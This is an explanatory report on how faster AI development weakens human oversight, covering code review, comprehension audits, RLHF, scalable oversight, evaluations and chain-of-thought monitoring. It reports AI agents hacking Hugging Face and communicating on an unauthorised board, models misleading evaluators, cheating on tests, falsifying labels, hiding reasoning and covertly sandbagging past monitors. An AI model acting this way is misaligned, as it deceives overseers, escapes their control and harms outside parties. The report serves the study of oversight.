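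The fall was nearly as steep for pull requests without signs of AI use. Some of these probably contained AI-written code that the analysis could not detect, and reviewers may have had less time for everyone's work. Review coverage held up better than comment rates. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use still had a human reviewer. The share was lower for AI-assisted ones, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight.

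### Measures that would reveal the gap

Chan and colleagues propose a measure that could answer questions revert rates leave open. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, including code, analyses of experiments and logs of training progress. For each item, it would record what kind of review took place, which defects people later found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If lightly reviewed work had as few defects as closely reviewed work, the company would have some reason to be less concerned. It would have to compare similar items, since reviewers tend to review the riskiest changes most closely.

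This is one of 14 metrics in their proposal. Others track how researchers divide their time, how much AI contributes to decisions such as launching a large training run, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. The proposal also includes counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research, and experiments that measure how often a company's monitoring catches a model instructed to sabotage its work. The metrics work best together. For example, a rise in defects would be more worrying if AI were also taking part in more high-stakes decisions.

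Permission lists and surveys about major decisions would be among the easiest metrics to start with, while tracking defects would take the most effort. All of these metrics have limits. A written rule may require human approval that takes two seconds in practice. Defect counts depend on later checks, which may be better at finding mistakes made by people than mistakes made by AI. Many of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to act once they look alarming. Outsiders would mostly have to trust figures that companies collect about themselves.

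Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some related figures, such as how often people have to step in while agents work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has set a level at which such a figure would trigger a limit on development. They also object that these figures don't measure whether staff understand the work. A researcher might step in five times because the output looked wrong, without reading the code.

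### Loss of comprehension

People can lose their understanding of a system even when they have enough time to review it. Much of what an engineer knows about a codebase comes from building it, debugging it and making mistakes in it. If AI does that work, the engineer still has the authority to approve changes but gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge them. Hiring more reviewers shortens the review queue but does not restore this knowledge.

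Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Because the developers were learning something new, the results may apply more to future staff than to experts who already know their systems. Among experts, there are only anecdotal signs of the same problem. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

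Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test for this. An independent auditor would choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. The auditor would then call them at short notice to a meeting much like a thesis defence. For up to about 90 minutes, they would explain, without AI help, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The auditor would grade what they understood when they approved the work, so last-minute study should not count.

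No single person would need to know everything, but every important aspect would need somebody who knows it. The standard is demanding for design, code and process, and less so for results. It does not require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

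Audits avoid part of the queue problem because they rely on sampling, so auditors could monitor a fast-growing volume of work with little extra effort. If people fail to understand 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the company produces a thousand contributions a quarter or ten thousand. If the failure rate were 5%, 17 audits would have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Random audits can show that people across a company are failing to understand the work, but they are a poor way to find the one misunderstood change that matters most.

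Nobody has yet piloted the idea at a frontier laboratory. Auditors would need to be as expert as the staff they question, and few such people are available. They might also depend on the company for income or access, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer external auditors whom the company does not choose. The most serious objection is that if staff must understand all important work before relying on it, research can go no faster than people can learn. The proposal is designed to impose this limit, but companies in a race will want to weaken the standard.

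### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. At a minute per item, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all.

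In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models also gained access to a customer of the technology company Modal Labs and to a user's account on another service.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. But Axios reports that a security monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had some capacity for oversight and did not use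 it. More monitoring would not have helped much if nobody followed up on the alerts.

The incident happened during security tests, and the agents' task invited hacking, so it does not show how agents behave during ordinary research. But it does show that hundreds of AI agents can act together for days without the company responsible knowing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem is not resolved. The automatic pause matters most because it does not depend on a busy person noticing the alert.

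### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer could read 70,000 messages as they arrive, which no team of people could do. AI reviewers are cheap enough to check every change, they do not get tired, and a company can run more of them as output grows. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the system would have raised flags. The company that He and colleagues studied used AI to review most of its code and saw no sudden drop in quality.

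In the queue example, suppose an AI reviewer checks all 200 changes and catches 70% of faults, independently of the human reviewers, who still check 120. The number of escaped faults falls from 2.3 a day to about 0.7, close to its original level. On these assumptions, AI review solves most of the problem without more human reviewers.

An AI reviewer may not be independent of the AI that wrote the code, because the two may share blind spots, particularly if they are copies of one model. If the coding AI misread an instruction in a plausible way, the reviewer may misread it the same way. If the coding AI learned in training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the reviewer probably learned that too. A company's AI reviewer might catch 70% of the faults in human-written code but only 35% of those its own model makes. About 1.5 faults a day would then escape, twice as many as the company expects.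 Adding more copies of the same reviewer would not help much, since they would tend to miss the same faults.

This is already close to how some researchers work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has produced. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. Researchers have only begun to evaluate AI code reviewers, as He and colleagues note. The size of the shared blind spots is therefore still unknown, and the 35% above is only an illustration.

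A company could reduce the problem by using an AI reviewer from a different developer, although models trained on similar data may still have similar weaknesses. It could also plant known faults in the code and count how many the reviewer finds, but this only tests for the kinds of faults that people have thought of. A better check would be for people to examine a random sample of the changes that AI reviewers have passed and count the faults. This requires the company to keep enough people who still understand the code.

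## Human feedback becomes a weaker training signal

Companies use human judgement to train their models as well as to check the models' work. When a code reviewer misses a fault, it stays in that piece of code, but when people reward a bad answer during training, the model learns to give more answers like it.

Human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, used to train the model. It can become less useful when models are so capable that people can't tell good work from work that only looks good, or when development is so fast that careful judgements arrive too late. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents and their failures, similarly distinguishes agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise from agents that act faster than people can review. Hiring more judges or waiting longer can fix a delay, but neither helps much when the judges can't understand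 the work.

### How human feedback trains a model

People can often recognise a good answer, even though nobody can write a formula for one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes the standard steps. A model produces several responses to the same request, and people judge which are better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its responses score highly with the reward model.

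Developers need the reward model because this last step involves far more responses than people could read. But the reward model also copies the weaknesses of the people judging the responses. If judges tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the AI can raise its score by sounding more confident without being right more often. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

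Human preferences can be unreliable even for simple choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had stated between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. When Wu deliberately corrupted training labels, the reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong, but the standard accuracy check barely changed. A company that rushed its judges could therefore damage its feedback without noticing it in the usual measurements.

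### Work that only looks good

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how their human evaluators checked code.

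The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Increase in outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training |
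|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained models as with the originals, but most of them still made more mistakes. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests even when it was wrong. Nobody had told either model to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the reward was the main cause of the problem.

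These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The passages were not beyond human understanding, since groups of three to five people without time limits had set the correct answers. Judges with more time would probably catch some of the errors, but faster development makes that time harder to find. Unhurried feedback may not be enough either, because the model that misled evaluators was trained on ratings that people gave to similar answers without time limits.

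More time also stops helping when the work is too difficult for the judge. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

### Judgements that arrive too late

Developers usually collect human judgements in batches before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this delays training and can leave the feedback out of date. People may have judged an earlier version of the model, while the current version makes different mistakes. If the current version pads its answers in a new way, the old judgements may not discourage it.

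If a company needs 50,000 comparisons and employs 100 judges for 40 hours a week, the judges would finish in about two weeks at ten minutes per comparison. As the model takes on longer tasks, each comparison might take two hours, and the same team would then need 25 weeks. If the company releases a new model every three months, the judgements would arrive nearly two models late.

With 1,200 judges, the company could get back to two weeks. That would be expensive, but it would solve the problem if enough qualified people were available. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the comprehension audits, know of no research on how human overseers could keep pace when AI produces code and experiments in bulk.

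Human judgements of earlier models remain useful for training later ones if the models behave in similar ways. A company that releases small updates every month may therefore lose less of this feedback's value than one that makes a large jump twice a year. The loss is greatest when large changes come quickly, as they would in a strong self-improvement loop.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

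A model might still learn the right lesson from imperfect judgements. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, a method they called weak-to-strong learning.

The researchers measured how much of the performance gap the larger model recovered. If the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the larger one would get 90% right after training on correct answers, then scoring 75% after training on the small model's labels recovers half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also favored its own confident predictions over the smaller model's labels.

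The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, which is the job of a reward model. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. It also copied some of its supervisor's errors. Supervising superhuman AI could be harder still, because GPT-4's training text already included human-level work on these tasks, and there may be no such examples of work beyond human ability.

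Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the gap in ability grows. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, usually with AI help. Engels and colleagues set models against each other in four games:

- In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify the one who is secretly working against them.
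- In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They measured the gap in Elo points, a rating scale from chess. A 400-point gap means that the stronger side should win about ten out of eleven direct contests. At that gap in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

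These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Companies might do something similar in a self-improvement loop by having each model judge its successor. The size of each jump matters in this scheme, so small jumps are not necessarily more dangerous when they happen quickly. But people do not improve with each generation, so the gap between them and the newest model grows as fast as AI improves.

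Speed also creates more opportunities for failure. If every generation has the same independent chance *p* of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one over *n* generations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the chance of avoiding one for five years would be 60% with two generations a year and 36% with four. This calculation is too pessimistic for ordinary training failures, since a company can withdraw a bad model and try again.

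The games are much simpler than real training, and the researchers told the models to act as adversaries, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what would happen at a company. The large differences between games are more useful because they suggest that the design of the oversight task affects whether extra intelligence helps the overseer or the system it oversees.

### AI feedback and written principles

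The cheapest substitute for human feedback is an AI judge. It can assess outputs almost as fast as developers can generate them, which largely removes the delay. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost. Many systems still use some human supervision to control label quality.

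Companies can also use Constitutional AI, a method in which people write principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare responses. People no longer have to judge each response, but they still have to choose the principles and check how the model applies them. For example, the principle "be honest" does not settle whether a summary may leave out an awkward result. According to Burns and colleagues, the method still uses an initial phase of RLHF.

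An AI judge can become less reliable as training continues. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. They used the correct answers only to measure the trained model's accuracy. After a while, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

The model had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by the time it was 60% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a fake verdict inside a mathematics answer. But in a task without known answers, a company that looked only at the rewards would think the model was improving.

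Like AI code reviewers, AI judges can share blind spots with the models they assess. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to repair flawed responses with and without user comments. The models were 15.5 percentage points less accurate at judging responses they could fix only with the comments than at judging responses they could fix alone. Human feedback therefore helped most where the AI judge was least accurate. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), AI agents that assessed their own work mostly rated it highly, even when they had failed.

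A company can test its AI judge against human preferences before using it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several benchmarks for this purpose. These benchmarks still depend on people to supply good comparisons, and a judge that passes them can fail after a model has trained for weeks to get high scores from it.

### Debate and AI-assisted judging

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. Researchers hope each system will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would miss alone. People may judge the debates themselves, or only write the rules and check an AI judge's decisions.

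Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model did not lose accuracy as it had in the original experiment. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

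Debate recovered almost half of the gap but needed more training steps, which makes it less attractive to a company in a hurry. Without a word limit, the critic soon won nearly every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers tested only mathematics and expect that judges will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive argument in subjects without a clear right answer.

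Elasky and colleagues tested debate with five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so a company could save time by leaving out the later rounds. Five pairs are too few to show that these conditions predict success elsewhere.

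*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

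The two groups started at different levels, so the 16-point gain may overstate the advantage of debate. The debate group finished about nine points ahead. The best method, a weighted vote among several judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even then, people chose the wrong one of two statements about a third of the time, which is a lot of noise for a training signal.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges started with much higher scores than the people, so they had less room to improve. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. When similar models discussed a question, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Carro and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about training AI without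 people.

In a simpler form of AI assistance, a model points out possible flaws and a person makes the decision. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such criticism helped people find errors in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. It is uncertain whether this help keeps up as the work gets harder. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

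### Research that computers can grade

AI progress may not need much human feedback. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a model has become more accurate. People write the tests and choose the measure, and the program can then grade thousands of attempts without further human feedback.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the weak-to-strong problem, using two small models. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days by adjusting existing methods. This is strong evidence that AI can make progress by itself when success can be clearly measured.

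One of the agents' best ideas was less successful outside the experiment. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score moved, which revealed the correct label. People still had to notice the cheating and design better tests. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, was moving from coming up with ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations.

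Some of a model's behaviour can be measured too. Anthropic notes that benchmarks and automated audits now quantify common failures such as deception and flattery. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on these problems, and guidance from experienced human researchers did not improve their results. But people had already identified the failures and built tests for them. A harmful behaviour that nobody has described has no benchmark, and an agent optimising existing scores has little reason to look for it.

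Intentions are even harder to grade. An honest model and one that has learned what its testers want to hear may give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers must interpret indirect evidence, such as an experiment on a different model that they deliberately trained to behave badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts may disagree about how much such an experiment reveals. Dividing the problem into smaller questions can help, but some of those questions will also require difficult judgements. Nobody yet knows how often the smaller questions are easier.

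Automatic grading therefore does little to reduce this risk. A company can use it to keep making its models better at coding and mathematics while the feedback that shapes their honesty gets worse. If weak human feedback slowed all progress, developers would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Automatic grading removes much of that pressure and makes the problem easier to overlook.

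## Less time to evaluate and understand each model

When a model learns a bad habit from weak feedback, a company can still catch it by evaluating the model before people rely on it. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. They take time, and when development speeds up, models change more during a testing period of the same length.

### What eight weeks of testing covers

Since 2024, the best models have gained about 15 points a year on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. If a company spends eight weeks evaluating each new model, the best score rises by about 2.3 points during each evaluation at that rate.

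| Speed of development | Points gained in eight weeks | Evaluation time that keeps the gain at 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 2.3 | 8 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 4.6 | 4 weeks |
| Five times as fast | 11.5 | 11 days |

OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. GPT-5 could do about half of the software tasks that take a human expert a little over two hours. Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If AI progress ran at five times its usual speed, models would gain two-thirds of those 17 points during an eight-week evaluation. ECI points don't translate neatly into danger, but by the time a company finished testing one model, a very different one could already be in use.

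If the company waits for the results before building on the model, it loses eight weeks to its rivals. If it goes ahead, the results will be for a model that its staff have already replaced. It could also cut the evaluation to four weeks or 11 days, but it would find less. In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react," according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

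Testers can save time when a new model is only a small step beyond one they have already studied. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR relied on its earlier judgment that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain severe risks. It then checked that the new model's abilities were on trend and that OpenAI had made no risky changes to its architecture, training incentives or access to tools. This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on development staying close to the trend. A self-improvement loop could produce larger steps, and several small steps in quick succession can add up to a large one before anyone repeats the full evaluation.

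Outside testers often get far less than eight weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. AISI could not finish testing how easily Astra might escape monitoring while working as an agent.

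### Which parts of testing can go faster

METR's best-known evaluation estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first set up access to the model and adjust the software around it so that it performs as well as it can. They then run the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

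That is about as long as Anthropic has promised to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is 14 days. In that time, a company could complete one careful measurement of this kind, though it could run other tests at the same time. More computers and better software would shorten the runs, and METR is trying to speed up the rest of the process.

Building the tasks is much harder to speed up. To time a task, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. They can work in parallel, but each person must finish the whole task, and METR excludes tasks that people could easily split up. A 160-hour task therefore takes one person four working weeks, and a failed attempt gives no completion time.

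Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months. At that rate, AI would go from handling 16-hour tasks to handling 160-hour tasks in about 13 months, or in less than seven months if progress were twice as fast. METR can save some time by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, as it already does for some tasks, but estimates are weaker evidence than recorded times.

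Expert judgement also takes time. When METR assessed Anthropic, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. More test runs would not have resolved this uncertainty.

Some evidence about a model's risks appears only after its release, once people have used it for months. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release.

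In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR reached this conclusion 16 weeks after that date, by which time Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to dates in The Indian Express.

### How tests wear out

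A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it, so their scores are little help in telling which is stronger. METR had this problem twice within a few months. In a January 2026 post on its updated set of tasks, METR (2026) reported raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, described the larger set as already "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR warned that it considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

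To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve falls to 50%. If the model succeeds at almost everything, this point lies near or beyond the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve, and scoring those tasks differently can change it substantially.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model before Astra, showed how far. In some tasks it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, or used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. It got very different results depending on how it counted the cheating:

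| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too far beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Relying on the trend is reasonable while progress is steady but risky during acceleration, when testers most need to notice that a model is above the trend.

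Even reliable time horizons are harder to interpret than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of equal doublings in time horizon may hide progress that speeds up or slows down.

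In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. If he is right, models are less dangerous than their scores suggest, and companies may have more time than the ECI calculation implies.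 But he uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and his findings are another reason to doubt that current tests measure what matters.

Other test developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI claims that Astra saturates three benchmarks, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity), and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (handling unfamiliar environments). But ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, recorded only 62.7% with the standard setup it uses to compare models, so that benchmark is not yet saturated.

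Tests for dangerous abilities can become ambiguous as well as saturated. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help with known biological and chemical threats. Astra exceeded the warning level on three, and OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra refused many questions because of its safety training. It scored 63%, or 90% if OpenAI counted the refusals as correct. OpenAI sensibly uses the higher figure, but the test could not show whether Astra's knowledge was above the 80% warning level.

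### Models that recognise tests

METR reports that AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them and behave better than they otherwise would. To address this, METR has considered highly realistic simulations, but it doesn't know whether they are feasible.

Researchers usually measure this awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples of Astra, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest effort level. This method misses awareness that a model doesn't write down, so the true rates could be higher.

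Short evaluations make good results difficult to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given the model's awareness of testing and the short time available.

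To make its own test more realistic, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks in which its staff had used AI. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had both Astra and Sol complete that turn, and used another AI model to imitate the software tools' responses. A monitoring system then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's.

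Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol did in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. An AI judge also compared the simulated responses with the original ones and mistook the simulation for the real thing 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation. This is much better evidence than an artificial test, but the models may have been aware of being tested without mentioning it in their reasoning.

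The exercise also shows why large tests are useful. Astra received about one serious flag for every 1,600 tasks. If OpenAI had run only 1,000 tasks, it would have had a better than even chance of seeing none.

A model that suspects it is being tested might also behave worse, because it thinks its actions won't cause real harm. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment. The model attacked simulated open-source projects outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. AISI also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

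METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out. Astra has roughly half as many serious flags as Sol and mentions tests more often. Better training could explain the drop in flags, as OpenAI believes, but outsiders would see the same scores if Astra had instead become better at avoiding its monitors.

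### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other AI models to search this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. This works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions, so OpenAI avoids penalising bad thoughts during training. A model could respond to the penalty by hiding them.

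OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra tends to write less of it and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It is also much better at controlling what it writes there. In one standard test, users ask a model to write its reasoning in an unusual way, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When a user told Astra not to think about a history question, it filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

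Astra can also do more than Sol without writing anything. AISI estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, but cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It adds that reliable measurements will need longer tasks, and METR's evaluation has the same problem.

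The most worrying result concerns sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge. When it also told them to hide this, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. A separate monitor that OpenAI uses in its normal operations had access to the models' full output and caught almost none of either model's errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. A model could therefore appear harmless by deliberately failing a test for dangerous abilities.

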